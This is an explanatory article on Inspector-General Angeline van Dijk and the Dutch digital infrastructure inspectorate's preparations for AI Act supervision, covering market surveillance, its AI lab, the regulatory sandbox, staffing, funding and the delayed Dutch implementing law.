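# Angeline van Dijk on supervising AI: market surveillance and the capacity of regulators

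## Van Dijk, the inspectorate and the place of AI in its reports

Angeline van Dijk is Inspector-General of the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure. The RDI is a government inspectorate that allocates radio frequencies, checks electronic products and supervises the cybersecurity of companies on which the country depends. The Dutch cabinet has also chosen the RDI and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch Data Protection Authority, as the two coordinators for supervision of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation that sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. Van Dijk has spoken and written about what AI inspectors should look at and the skills, money and cooperation they need.

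### From telecom agency to inspectorate

Until January 2023 the RDI was called Agentschap Telecom. Its traditional work is keeping the radio spectrum usable, and it still does a lot of this. Before the NATO summit of June 2025, it had solar panel installations within 1,500 metres of about ten essential antennas switched off, because the installations' electronics can disturb the emergency services' radio network. The RDI describes the operation in its annual report for 2025, *Toekomstgericht toezicht in een wereld onder spanning* ("Future-oriented supervision in a world under strain").

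AI was one of many new tasks for the RDI, whose remit now extends far beyond telecom. Its staff also deal with digging damage to underground cables, measuring instruments, precious metals, satellites and the accessibility of digital products. A Dutch cybersecurity act adds thousands of organisations to those it supervises. The RDI falls under the minister of Economic Affairs but works across sectors for several ministries, as it explains in its multi-year plan for 2026–2030, *Verantwoord verweven?* ("Responsibly interwoven?"). Ministries other than Economic Affairs account for about 24% of the revenue the RDI expects in 2026, compared with 20% in the 2025 budget. They pay partly for supervision and partly for spectrum licences.

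Van Dijk has signed the inspectorate's plans as Inspector-General since at least February 2024, using the Dutch law title *mr.* The most recent text signed by Van Dijk is the foreword to the annual report for 2025. The state secretary for economic affairs sent that report to parliament on 17 June 2026 with a covering letter, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026).

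### Market surveillance, the CE mark and high-risk AI

The AI Act takes its procedures from European product law, which the RDI has long applied to radios, chargers and routers. Before selling such a product in the EU, the maker checks it against the European requirements, draws up a technical file and puts the CE mark on it. The mark is the maker's own declaration that the product meets the requirements, and for most products no public authority examines the product or the file before sale.

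Market surveillance comes afterwards. A national government appoints a market surveillance authority for a given kind of product or use. The authority takes products from shops, web platforms or the border, asks for the file and tests them where needed. If a product fails, the authority can order the company to correct it, restrict its sale or take it off the market.

The RDI calls this essentially a system of trust, in which compliance begins with correct paperwork. Its own inspections show that this trust can fail. In the second quarter of 2025, the RDI, customs and the product safety authority NVWA spent eleven days at Schiphol airport checking goods from very large online platforms, mostly electronics and toys, and found a large share unreliable. Typical defects in such goods are a missing file, a missing Dutch manual or an incorrect CE mark. Products also regularly fail the technical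 requirements, creating a risk of fire or network disruption.

Under the AI Act the same steps apply to software that may have no physical form. The Act bans some uses of AI outright and attaches transparency duties to others, so that people know, for example, when they are talking to a chatbot. Between the ban and the lighter duties lies the high-risk AI system, which a company may put on the market only if it meets strict requirements. There are two routes into this category:

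- The AI works as a safety component of a product that already falls under European product rules, such as a lift, a machine or a medical device.
- The AI serves a purpose on a list of sensitive ones, among them credit scoring, law enforcement, migration and the running of critical infrastructure.

The provider of such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Depending on the type of system, the provider then assesses it or has another party assess it, and applies the CE mark. From then on, a market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and examine the system.

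An AI system is harder to judge this way than a charger. In the 2026–2030 plan, the RDI observes that an update, or the lack of one, may make a digital product that is secure today insecure tomorrow, and that the rise of AI forces supervisors to look at both the product and the setting in which people use it.

The European Commission, not the RDI, supervises general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), members of the Dutch lower house ask whether this leaves supervision of the biggest models open to lobbying and to pressure from the American government. The Commission started enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to Monterie's *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (2026). A Dutch supervisor deals with such a model mainly when another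 company has built it into its own system.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, but each state still has to name its supervisors and give them powers. The Netherlands is to do this through the Implementation Act (Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening), a bill that parliament has not yet received. The cabinet wants ten market surveillance authorities, according to its letter to parliament of 20 April 2026, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026). In the accompanying diagram, *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur*, the RDI shares supervision of critical infrastructure with the transport inspectorate ILT and is the central contact point for the whole Act.

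In June 2026 the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, judged the draft workable in principle but asked for changes to the division of tasks and to conditions such as capacity and data sharing, according to Drimble's *Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening uitvoerbaar, maar aanpassingen nodig voor effectief toezicht* (2026). At the end of August, state secretary Aerdts (2026), in *Planningsbrief aan de Vaste Commissie voor Digitale Zaken 2026/27*, scheduled the Implementation Act for the second quarter of 2027. A further bill, planned for the third quarter, would update the Dutch implementing acts to reflect the "digital omnibus", a European package that amends several digital laws.

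The cabinet has accepted that the Implementation Act will take effect later than the AI Act prescribes. In the Tweede Kamer, the VVD asked whether the Commission might start an infringement procedure, and JA21 asked which powers supervisors can use in the meantime. Parliament was still discussing the subject in November, when El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026), in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s*, proposed an inventory of what supervision of the Act requires.

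The EU's postponement of part of the AI Act has reduced the effect of the Dutch delay. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of the high-risk requirements were to start in August 2026. Monterie (2026) reports in *AP waarschuwt* that the date is now December 2027 for the test that certain organisations must carry out before they start using a high-risk system. If the bill arrives on schedule, both houses of parliament will have between five and eight months to pass it before that duty begins, which is tight for a bill that has to appoint ten authorities.

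### AI in the RDI's plans and annual report

The RDI's documents show how its idea of AI changed while it waited for this law. AI features most prominently in the annual plan for 2024, *Netwerksamenwerking voor een betrouwbare digitale infrastructuur* ("Network cooperation for a reliable digital infrastructure"), dated February of that year. It was one of five central themes, with its own chapter, alongside cooperation, digital resilience, the energy transition and the infrastructure itself.

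The chapter is vague about the dangers of AI. The RDI speaks of "unknown unknowns", meaning that society does not yet know which opportunities and threats AI will bring, or how they will differ between sectors. The chapter is fairly specific about the RDI's tasks for the year. The RDI planned to work out the Dutch system of supervision with the AP, lead the coordination among European supervisors, help write standards, develop frameworks for the ethical use of AI with the European Commission and UNESCO, and take steps towards an AI lab. The EU had not yet formally adopted the AI Act, and the RDI named both the Act and existing legislation as a basis for supervising AI.

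Eight months later, the theme was absent from the multi-year plan for 2025–2029, the first of two successive plans titled *Verantwoord verweven?*. The plan has a short paragraph on AI, which it names alongside quantum technology as one of the two most important "disruptive technologies" of the moment. The RDI uses this term for technologies that significantly change established ways of working or make them superfluous. It notes that the companies it supervises increasingly use AI, attributes the speed of development to large language models, and concludes that it must invest in knowledge. The plan repeats one sentence from the 2024 plan unchanged, on making sure that AI in the digital domain is reliable and trustworthy, but omits the "unknown unknowns".

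Van Dijk's foreword to that plan names AI in passing, and two later chapters also mention it. In the chapter on network security, the RDI treats AI, like quantum technology, as something that can improve protection but can also help people exploit weaknesses. The chapter on devices lists AI and new European cybersecurity rules as reasons for a new type of standard and a broader assessment of risk. The plan doesn't mention the AI Act, although the Act had entered into force in August 2024 and the plan discusses other new European laws by name. This is probably because nobody had settled the RDI's role, as the AP and the RDI delivered their final advice on the Dutch system only at the end of 2024. The plan therefore treats AI mainly as a trend to watch. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2024), which presented the plan to parliament, likewise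 lists AI among examples of rapid technological change.

AI returned as a legal task in the October 2025 plan for 2026–2030. The plan lists "Coordination and supervision of the AI Act" first among three focus points for products in 2026, ahead of the Cyber Resilience Act (an EU law on the security of digital products) and unsafe goods from web shops. The RDI intends to act as supervisor, coordinator of the other supervisors and single point of contact, but it will take on the supervision only if it receives sufficient structural funding. The plan also includes a risk that was absent a year earlier, an international AI race that harms responsible use.

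The wording also changed. The earlier plan had a chapter on safe "devices", which is now about safe "products" because software controls more and more devices and is increasingly a product itself. This small edit makes AI part of ordinary market surveillance, whereas the year before it had mainly been an outside influence on that work.

The RDI expected to finish its preparations in 2026 and start its AI Act roles that year. That forecast no longer holds, at least for formal powers under the Act, because of the date for the Implementation Act.

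The annual report for 2025 gives more space to AI than either multi-year plan does. Most of one page out of 28 covers AI supervision and the preparation of a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and supervisors work out together how unclear rules apply to a new system. The AI lab has its own paragraph in another chapter. The report describes some concrete steps towards what the plans had announced: a coordination centre with the AP, training for supervisors, meetings with colleagues abroad and advice on the draft Implementation Act.

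The section opens with the RDI's claim that it has supervised the use of AI since 2021. This cannot mean supervision under the AI Act, which the Commission only proposed that year. The RDI connects the date with its existing tasks on infrastructure, and on products and services that use automated systems, which fits what it wrote in 2024 about existing legislation as a basis. Inspectors can examine AI under those tasks, for instance when it is part of a radio device. But nearly all the AI work the section describes is preparation. It names no AI system that inspectors examined and no measure they took, whereas elsewhere in the report the RDI counts the municipalities where it measured mobile coverage and the certificates it approved.

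The newest plan, for 2027–2031, went to parliament in October 2026. The covering letter, *Meerjarenplan Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI)* (2026), on the parliamentary monitor 1848.nl, sums up the RDI's work as the availability, continuity and reliability of the digital infrastructure, the same three terms Van Dijk used in the opening text of the 2024 plan. The Implementation Act should reach parliament in 2027, the plan's first year, and the December deadline falls in the same year.

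In January 2024 the minister of Economic Affairs sent parliament a report called *De staat van de digitale infrastructuur* ("The state of the digital infrastructure"). It is not part of the inspectorate's series of plans and reports, although its title sounds like that of an RDI annual report, and it is not evidence of what the RDI or Van Dijk thinks about AI.

### Van Dijk's words and the institution's

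Van Dijk signed only the opening texts in the RDI documents from 2024 to 2026. In these texts, she gives AI as an example of fast innovation in 2024 and again in the plan for 2025–2029. In the foreword for 2026–2030, she calls it an almost inexhaustible source of knowledge, lists the security risks of AI systems among the country's vulnerabilities, and includes responsible AI applications among the things the RDI watches over. The foreword to the annual report for 2025 does not mention AI.

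Even the signed texts are partly institutional. The RDI adopts its multi-year plan and the Inspector-General then submits it to the minister for approval, according to an internal ministry memo, *Meerjarenplan 2025-2029 Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur* (Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, 2024). The RDI is an independent supervisor, but a member of the government presents its annual report to parliament (Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, 2026).

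The foreword for 2025–2029 also repeats whole sentences from the 2024 text, but drops blockchain from the list of innovations. It also omits the most pointed sentence of the earlier version, in which Van Dijk said that the traditional, sector-by-sector approach to supervision no longer suffices. A signed foreword is therefore good evidence of a position Van Dijk endorses, but weaker evidence of a personal opinion than an interview or a quoted remark. The unsigned chapters give the RDI's position. The advice of late 2024 is a joint position that the AP and the RDI issued on behalf of all the supervisors, so no sentence in it can be attributed to Van Dijk personally.

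## Choosing what to inspect and leaving room for innovation

Van Dijk explained how the RDI chooses what to inspect in an interview with Computable (2023), a Dutch IT magazine, ahead of that year's general election. She spoke mostly about cybersecurity and connected devices and only briefly about AI. The interview is still relevant to AI because she described the planned AI lab as a rough counterpart of the RDI's lab for connected devices, and she later made similar points about AI.

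### From early signs to fines

The work starts with noticing developments early. Van Dijk said that Agentschap Telecom concentrated on compliance and enforcement, whereas the RDI acts more as a *maatschappelijk regisseur*, roughly a stage director for society. When the interviewer suggested that supervisors always lag behind technology, she pointed to the time her staff spend following developments with other supervisors and with companies. In the device lab, they work with manufacturers to test new products against upcoming rules. She wanted politicians to look ahead on AI too, with scenarios for safety requirements, the labour market and the choice of models.

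The RDI then maps the risks to decide what to inspect. Van Dijk named solar panels and charging points as high-risk connected products whose cybersecurity the RDI checks on its own initiative. She expects companies to do much of the mapping themselves. Both the supplier and the user of a new technology should know which risks it brings, estimate their impact and decide which they find acceptable. They should then make a plan, test it and adjust it, much as the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems.

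The RDI gives companies guidance before new rules apply. In 2023 manufacturers were already trying to meet European cybersecurity requirements that had not yet taken effect, and Van Dijk wanted the RDI to visit companies early so that they knew what it would expect. She calls this cooperation "co-creatie" (co-creation) and admits that not everyone likes having a supervisor so close at first. The RDI has done the same for AI. Its unsigned *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI*, written for members of parliament in October 2024, mentions joint guidance with the National Cyber Security Centre on introducing systems built on general-purpose AI without creating security risks.

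Inspectors look inside a company's systems where necessary. Van Dijk said the RDI can compel any company to allow this look "under the hood", and that it is worth much more than judging the company on paper, for example by an ISO certificate. A manufacturer has to show that it understands how its IT, its industrial control systems and its suppliers fit together, and what this means for security. Van Dijk also said that supervised companies have to report incidents, and that a company that never reports any, or reports very often, can expect a visit from the RDI.

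Her ranking of the evidence is convincing, since a company can follow every certified procedure and still misjudge how its systems depend on each other. But such inspections take specialists and time, so regulators will still check paperwork first for most companies. The RDI, the Dutch authority for cybersecurity certification, also relies on certificates, and in 2025 it admitted two certification bodies and seven test laboratories to the European scheme. Inspecting the inside of an AI model may also reveal less than inspecting the inside of a charging point, because even developers often cannot explain from a model's internal numbers why it gives a particular answer. Inspectors would have to rely heavily on tests, data and records of use.

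Enforcement comes last. The measures Van Dijk listed start with putting a problem on the agenda and issuing warnings, followed by mandatory audits and binding instructions. The heaviest are fines and the *last onder dwangsom*, an order under which a company must pay a penalty if it does not comply. She would rather avoid the heavy measures, but said that the RDI does impose sanctions and acts when others ignore a problem.

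In her signed foreword to the annual report for 2025, Van Dijk writes that the effect on the public interest matters more than numbers and size, and that the RDI pursues this effect by focusing on problems and risks and intervening proportionately. She adds that the RDI has to make sharper choices because of new laws and tasks, and that supervision must move with innovation without losing sight of public interests. The report's unsigned introduction repeats the passage about numbers almost word for word, leaving out "proportionate", so the wording is the inspectorate's as much as hers.

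Having an effect is a better goal for a regulator than reaching a number of inspections, but it is harder for outsiders to check. They can check it more easily when the regulator states what result it expects, as the RDI does in its annual report for damage caused by digging. The RDI thinks too many cables and pipes are damaged this way, toughened its fines in 2025 and expects the damage to fall in 2026, so anyone can later see whether it fell. The report's section on AI supervision contains no such expectation.

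### Eleven days at Schiphol

The 2025 border action on goods from online platforms shows how inspection results can guide later choices about what to inspect. It mainly covered electronics and toys, so it provides no results on AI.

The European Commission initiated the action, and inspectors checked the products' paperwork and technology. The RDI concluded from the large share of unreliable products that the present e-commerce system offers too few guarantees of safety. Its account omits the number of products checked, the failure rate and how the inspectors chose the parcels. If they chose suspicious ones, the share of unreliable products is probably lower among all parcels than among those inspected.

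Choosing what to inspect matters because customs authorities check the compliance of only about 82 of every million products entering the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *Only 82 per million products entering EU are checked for compliance*, which draws on a Commission report. The number of checks rose from 305,143 in 2022 to 392,529 in 2024, but e-commerce grew faster.

The RDI concluded from the eleven days that inspectors should target products more precisely, the services should coordinate their capacity better, and customs can improve the filters it uses to pick out parcels. The RDI now uses customs data to identify risky products earlier. It is also developing a risk-weighing framework (*integraal risicoafwegingskader*) to spot trends and direct inspections to where the impact on society is greatest. It is starting with products and warns that improvements in e-commerce will not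 be visible soon.

A well-known weakness of choosing what to inspect based on earlier findings is that inspectors keep finding faults where they already look. Some random checks would help correct this, and would also produce the failure rate missing from the account of the Schiphol action.

The number of checks is growing. Douane (2026) reports in its update on Dutch customs that the Netherlands promised the Commission more checks, and that customs stepped up its supervision from December 2025 and took the lead in working with the market surveillance authorities. When customs opens more parcels, the supervisors who judge the contents have more work. A 2026 budget document of the Tweede Kamer therefore sets aside part of the new money for five of these supervisors, including the RDI.

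This method will need different data for AI. Software sold online doesn't go through customs, so supervisors would have to find risky systems through complaints, incident reports and tips from colleagues in other sectors. Van Dijk's rule of thumb about companies that report nothing, or report constantly, would be easier to apply to AI than the customs filters.

### The regulatory sandbox

For AI systems still in development, Van Dijk prefers the regulatory sandbox as a form of early contact. In an RDI press release of June 2024, she called it "a kind of breeding ground for responsible AI applications". She said supervisors can take account of innovation only if they cooperate with the developers and users of high-risk AI. Here she was speaking about AI itself, which she did not do in most of the 2023 interview.

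The Commission adopted detailed rules for sandboxes on 10 November 2026. Their recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, appear in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), on a Norwegian website about EU law. A case runs roughly as follows:

1. A company applies with an innovative AI system that it has not yet put on the market. The authority considers how unclear the rules are for this system, how much others could learn from the case and how it would benefit the public. It may also take its own capacity into account.
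2. The two sides agree on a sandbox plan, which covers the objectives, the safeguards against risks and the support the authority will give.
3. The company develops, trains or tests the system under supervision for a limited time, possibly in real-world conditions. The data protection authority takes part if the work involves personal data.
4. The company leaves with written proof of what it did and an exit report. Neither counts as approval. Supervisors and certifying bodies should nevertheless take the documents into account favourably, so that the later assessment goes faster.

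Small companies have priority and normally take part for free. A participant that keeps to the plan cannot be fined under the AI Act, according to Genicot's *From Blueprint to Reality* (2025).

The Dutch sandbox has so far consisted more of talks than of testing. In 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) said that it and the RDI had started a pilot with the other supervisors that year, in which they helped developers with questions about compliance. It added that a full sandbox would need investment. The European rules allow a sandbox that consists mainly of talks, but also encourage authorities to offer test facilities or refer companies to them.

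The pilot's main product is a design proposal for the Dutch sandbox, which the supervisors published on 25 March 2025, according to the list of AI publications in RDI's *Documenten*. They also presented a final report to the ministries, and the RDI used the findings in its advice on the Commission's rules and on the Implementation Act. The pilot demonstrably influenced the design of the sandbox, but its value to the participants is harder to judge because the RDI's annual report does not mention how many companies took part, what they asked or which unclear rules the supervisors clarified.

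The draft Implementation Act provides for one sandbox for all sectors. According to Conventus Law's summary, the market surveillance authorities would run it jointly, with the RDI and the AP as coordinators, and companies would apply through a digital portal. In the Tweede Kamer, the VVD asked how a single sandbox can serve companies that work on land, on water and in the air as well as companies that operate only online, and why the cabinet does not want more than one. D66 asked whether the sandbox would be accessible enough for start-ups and research institutes with little legal capacity.

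The sandbox does not appear to have opened yet. In May 2025 two members of parliament, Kathmann and Koekkoek, asked the government to give it priority because start-ups, smaller companies and public bodies need early clarity about the rules (*Motie van de leden Kathmann en Koekkoek*, 2025). Two months later the AP promised a start by August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Netherlands regulatory sandbox to launch by 2026 as EU clarifies AI rules* (2025). In the annual report for 2025, the RDI still expected a definitive start during 2026. By early December neither supervisor seems to have announced a start.

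The EU has postponed the deadline for national sandboxes by a year, to 2 August 2027 (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The new deadline is still tight, because the Implementation Act should reach parliament only one to four months earlier. The supervisors could extend the pilot in the meantime, because the Commission encourages pilots before member states formally appoint their authorities.

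### Close contact and quiet sanctions

Van Dijk told Computable that visits and joint pilots build a relationship of trust with companies, so the RDI knows what is going on and what is coming. She would rather spend money on working with companies to prevent incidents than on more awareness campaigns. This makes sense for AI, where developers know far more about their systems than any inspector and the technology changes faster than the law. A company that expects advice first is also more likely to mention a problem before it causes harm.

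The same closeness can make a supervisor dependent on the companies it supervises. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry more than the public. Even without bad faith, inspectors who learn about a technology mainly from its makers may adopt the makers' view of its risks, and an authority that has advised on a design will find it awkward to condemn it later. The Commission's sandbox rules offer some protection, since leaving the sandbox does not amount to approval. But supervisors are expected to give favourable weight to an exit report, which weakens that protection.

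The people who bear the risks of a test may also be left out of planning it. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) points out that in healthcare or employment, individuals bear the consequences of a failed test, which raises the question of how far supervised testing should go. A job applicant rejected by a faulty system has no say when the company and the authority draw up the sandbox plan. JA21 asked the cabinet how it will supervise sandbox activities and protect fundamental rights and safety. The Commission's rules let authorities involve civil society organisations where appropriate, and it would help if the Dutch supervisors did so routinely.

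Van Dijk's reluctance to publicize sanctions is harder to defend. She said the public does not always read about the RDI's measures because the RDI prefers not to broadcast them and does not want to harm companies unnecessarily. She called this the professional way to work. It has some merit while an investigation is under way or a security flaw is still open. But if the RDI stays silent after a case is closed, other companies cannot learn from it, customers do not know what the RDI found, and nobody outside can check whether it treats the companies it knows well more gently than others.

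These costs are probably higher for AI than for devices. Someone with a faulty charger may notice it overheating, but someone wrongly turned down by a credit-scoring system may never learn of the mistake.

Van Dijk described a preference in 2023, not a fixed rule, and the RDI could publish more while still meeting her concern about harm. It could report the yearly number of warnings, audits, binding instructions and fines for AI without naming the companies. It could also seek outside review, as it did in 2025, when two European counterparts assessed its supervision of measuring and weighing instruments. In their public report, they called it a well-organised, innovative and effective market surveillance authority. But the RDI recruited the reviewers itself, and they did not look at AI.

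## Expertise, staff, money and legal powers

Van Dijk wants inspectors to look inside companies' AI systems. This requires enough staff who understand the technology, money to pay them and a law that gives them access. The RDI started building expertise early, and its workforce has grown quickly. Money and legal powers for the AI Act depend on the cabinet and parliament, and have come more slowly.

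### The AI lab

Van Dijk told Computable in October 2023 that the RDI would soon open an AI lab. She wanted to build expertise early, so that the RDI could judge the effects of AI and act on them. The lab would work with companies and other supervisors to examine how algorithms work and look for ways to build in levels of safety.

The annual plan of February 2024 included a commitment to open the lab later that year (Computable, 2024). In its position paper of October 2024, the RDI told members of parliament that the lab was operational and that its inspectors were already assessing AI risks in their regular work. A year from announcement to operation is fast for a government body, though "operational" could mean anything from a very small team with basic equipment to a full test facility.

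Since 2025 the lab has had three tasks, which the RDI describes in its annual report for that year:

- **Observatory:** spotting new AI capabilities and risks early and explaining what they mean.
- **Forensics:** supporting inspections with evidence that holds up legally.
- **Dialogue:** taking part in the public debate and bringing interested parties together.

Forensics matters most for enforcement. An inspector who suspects that an AI system makes unsafe decisions in running an electricity grid has to show which version of the system was running, what data went in and what came out. Another expert should be able to repeat the inspector's test. This is difficult if the provider updates the system often, or if the same input can produce different answers. A company facing a fine will probably attack the evidence on these points.

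The lab's reported work in 2025 was mostly supporting the sandbox pilot, sharing knowledge with other supervisors, giving workshops for European colleagues and helping to organise international conferences. The RDI writes that being visible there shows that it understands the technology. A published test of an AI system would show this better. The report describes no inspection in which the lab supplied evidence.

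### Training supervisors with UNESCO

The RDI also helped train supervisors in other countries. In October 2023 it signed an agreement with UNESCO on behalf of the European working group of AI supervisors, which the RDI chairs. The European Commission was the third partner.

Huub Janssen, who chairs the group and is responsible for AI supervision at the RDI, explained the reason for the project in *Implementing the AI Act In Practice Panel*, a speech from the European Working Group of Competent Authorities on AI. He said most of the discussion had been about requirements for AI systems and their makers, and then asked, "what of our ability, as competent authorities, to supervise under the AI Act?" He called this question pivotal and said the work with UNESCO should produce methods supervisors can use, as well as frameworks.

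UNESCO trained about 700 supervisors from more than 15 EU countries, and the partners presented the results at a Dutch congress in December 2025. The course taught supervisors to assess an AI product together with the setting in which people use it and all the rules that apply to it. Janssen gave the example of AI in a medical device, which supervisors have to judge in the medical setting it was designed for. The teaching material included case studies and interactive games.

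The subject is sensible, because an inspector of lifts or hospitals already knows the setting and mainly has to learn how AI changes it. But 700 participants across that many countries is an average of fewer than 50 per country, and their number does not show how well they can now assess a system. A broad course also cannot replace specialists who can test a model.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the RDI planned for this difference in their final advice on the Dutch supervisory system, *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024). They advised that every authority that checks products should know enough to judge the effect of AI in its own field. The RDI should help when an authority lacks deeper knowledge or when it would be inefficient for that authority to acquire it. The advice also calls it unavoidable that supervisors learn how general-purpose models work, because companies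 build so many other systems on them.

### The RDI as a user of AI

The RDI gains some experience by using AI itself. Its AI-driven firmware scanner, which examines the software built into devices, won a prize in 2026. In its annual report for 2025, the RDI counted 12 algorithms in use and 23 in development, though "algorithm" is a broader term than AI. It entered two high-impact algorithms in the government's public algorithm register in 2025 and planned to add seven more in early 2026.

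Building such tools gives a supervisor useful practice in dealing with poor data, false alarms and human oversight, as the companies it inspects must. But the supervisor's own tools are easier to understand than a large model from a company that would rather keep secret how the model works.

### Staff

In the 2023 interview, Computable reported that the RDI would have about 430 full-time posts by the end of that year and would grow to 470. Most of the staff were engineers and IT auditors. The RDI ended 2023 slightly below the forecast, but passed 470 within a year. The table's figures up to 2025 come from the RDI's annual report, and those for 2026 are forecasts from its October 2025 plan.

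| Year | Full-time posts | Revenue (€ million) | Training as share of staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 373.8 | 60.7 | 1.74% |
| 2022 | 391.1 | 65.9 | 1.43% |
| 2023 | 424.3 | 75.2 | 1.66% |
| 2024 | 482.4 | 90.5 | 2.07% |
| 2025 | 497.4 | 101.5 | 1.48% |
| 2026 (expected) | 530 | 111.8 | – |

In 2023 Van Dijk said that many IT specialists and other people with technical knowledge were interested in working for the RDI, which had just started its own course in radio technology. She did not complain of a shortage. Later figures are consistent with this. The RDI added 73 posts in two years, and the average age of its staff fell from 48.8 to 46.1. Spending on external staff rose from €10.4 million to €12.0 million over the same period, but more slowly than revenue, so the RDI did not grow mainly by hiring consultants.

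None of these figures shows how many people work on AI. The new staff also have to supervise thousands of organisations under the cybersecurity act and prepare for the Cyber Resilience Act. The skills needed to test a radio transmitter are also not necessarily enough to test a language model. In the Tweede Kamer, JA21 pointed out that specialised AI knowledge is scarce on the labour market and asked how all the supervisors will get enough of it. The RDI's plan for 2026–2030 mentions "scarce capacity" across the whole organisation, in an unsigned chapter.

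The RDI's training spending and staffing forecast are less encouraging. The share of staff costs spent on training fell by more than a quarter in 2025, leaving roughly €1,800 per post, while the RDI was preparing for several new laws. This may matter little, since staff can also learn from colleagues and free courses. The RDI also expects to shrink after 2026, to 509 posts in 2030, although its work under the AI Act should begin in those years. The forecast may exclude posts that are not yet funded, but the chart in the plan gives only totals.

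### Money

As early as 2023, in the Computable interview, Van Dijk asked politicians to fund research into the consequences of AI, for instance through the future lab.

A year later, the RDI argued more broadly in its position paper that supervision can be effective only if all supervisors have enough money and staff to do their own part of the work and to cooperate. Each ministry normally pays for its own inspectorates, but the RDI suggested that central, government-wide funding might suit a task that cuts across all sectors. It also reminded members of parliament that they have the final say over the budget. Van Dijk did not sign the paper.

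The argument is good because, if each ministry pays separately, one with other priorities can leave a gap in the system, such as an education inspectorate that cannot tell the AP what goes wrong with AI in schools. Shared facilities are also hard to fund this way, because no single ministry has a strong reason to pay for a lab that helps everyone. But with central funding, someone still has to divide the money, and ministries may feel less responsible for the result. The RDI is also not neutral, since as a coordinator with a lab it would probably be among the main beneficiaries of central funding.

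Van Dijk signed the final advice of November 2024 with Monique Verdier, vice-chair of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). It contains no estimate of the staff or money required. The supervisors say they could not yet give one for AI in regulated products because the older product laws and the AI Act use different terms for the companies involved, so it is unclear how many companies each supervisor would have to watch. The AP and the RDI conclude that the advice will work in practice only if the conditions on staff and money are met.

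The supervisors had raised the same point in both earlier versions, which are attached to the final one. In November 2023 they asked for sufficient additional resources. In May 2024 they wrote that the allocation of money had to be agreed before they could accept the tasks.

The cabinet adopted most of the advice on who should do what, but did not say how much money this would take. In its letter of April 2026, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) writes that the new tasks may require extra money, or that supervisors may have to shift priorities within their existing budgets. Seventeen months after the final advice, the future authorities were still working out the costs.

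Members of parliament were sceptical about shifting priorities. PRO thought it unrealistic to expect supervisors to take on AI without becoming considerably more expensive. D66 asked whether the cabinet agreed that existing tasks must not suffer, and the CDA feared that the law would give supervisors tasks they lacked the money or specialists to carry out.

Their concern also applies to the RDI, even though its revenue is growing. Its 2026 budget lists its sources of funding, such as ministries and licence holders, but not how much it spends on AI. The RDI had a surplus of €3.6 million in 2025, but one year's surplus is no basis for permanent posts. This helps explain why the RDI insists on structural funding for both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act.

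The lack of money can also delay the legal powers. According to the ministry, the cabinet can submit the Implementation Act to parliament only when the bill is fully funded. The supervisors therefore have to wait for both the money and the powers until the ministries agree on who pays.

### Legal powers

Van Dijk discusses the missing powers in her foreword to the plan for 2026–2030. She writes that recent laws pay more attention to the risks of new technology, but that lawmaking lags behind. She adds that the RDI has a large task ahead, but part of its supervision is still being prepared because the legislation and its appointment as supervisor are not ready. In the meantime, it will keep pointing out problems and putting them on the agenda.

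She is writing about new tasks in general, of which the AI Act is only one. But the description fits AI well, since parts of the Act already bind companies while the Dutch authorities are still waiting for their powers. In the meantime, older laws cover some AI, and the ministry gives the example of algorithms that affect the stability and security of telecom networks.

The RDI can therefore visit companies, advise them and warn them about AI, but it cannot yet use the AI Act to demand a provider's technical file or take a system off the market. Van Dijk's preference for early contact suits this period, though it is less clear how well such contact works when a company knows that the RDI cannot impose sanctions.

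In the final advice, the supervisors also ask for the Implementation Act to let the RDI act when an AI system in a product does not fit within any one authority's field. They warn that the AI Act defines critical infrastructure differently from other European security laws. As a result, the high-risk requirements do not cover some infrastructure that the RDI would normally regard as critical, and giving the RDI more powers would not change that.

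The financial regulator, the AFM, reviewed whether it can carry out the law in its *Uitvoeringstoets verordening artificiele intelligentie*. It says the draft lacks rules on publication, and it wants better options for sharing confidential information. Clear rules on publication would also help with the RDI's habit of not publicising its measures, since the decision to publish would depend less on the supervisor's preference.

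### Do supervisors always lag behind?

In 2023, Van Dijk answered the objection that supervisors always lag behind technology by saying that following developments closely is the only way to stay aware of current and potential risks.

ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time. Developers now release major new models several times a year, and many systems built on them carry out long tasks on their own instead of only answering questions. The RDI needed about a year to get its lab running, and the training project with UNESCO took about two years. A supervisor's knowledge of a particular model can be out of date before the course ends. Knowledge of how hospitals or power grids use AI, and which laws apply there, lasts longer, which is another reason to teach it.

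A supervisor also doesn't need to be ahead of the developers, because the AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for documenting it, whichever model the system uses. The supervisor has to be able to tell whether that documentation is correct, which is difficult, but a well-staffed lab can probably do it for the systems that matter most. Van Dijk's answer is therefore reasonable on the question of knowledge.

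If the Implementation Act reaches parliament on schedule, about three and a half years will have passed since the interview, and following developments more closely would not have shortened that time. Van Dijk acknowledged this problem in the foreword of October 2025. An unsigned chapter of the same plan adds that the RDI can give companies guidance before a law is finished. Careful companies will probably follow it, but the RDI cannot use the AI Act against the others until it has the legal powers to do so.

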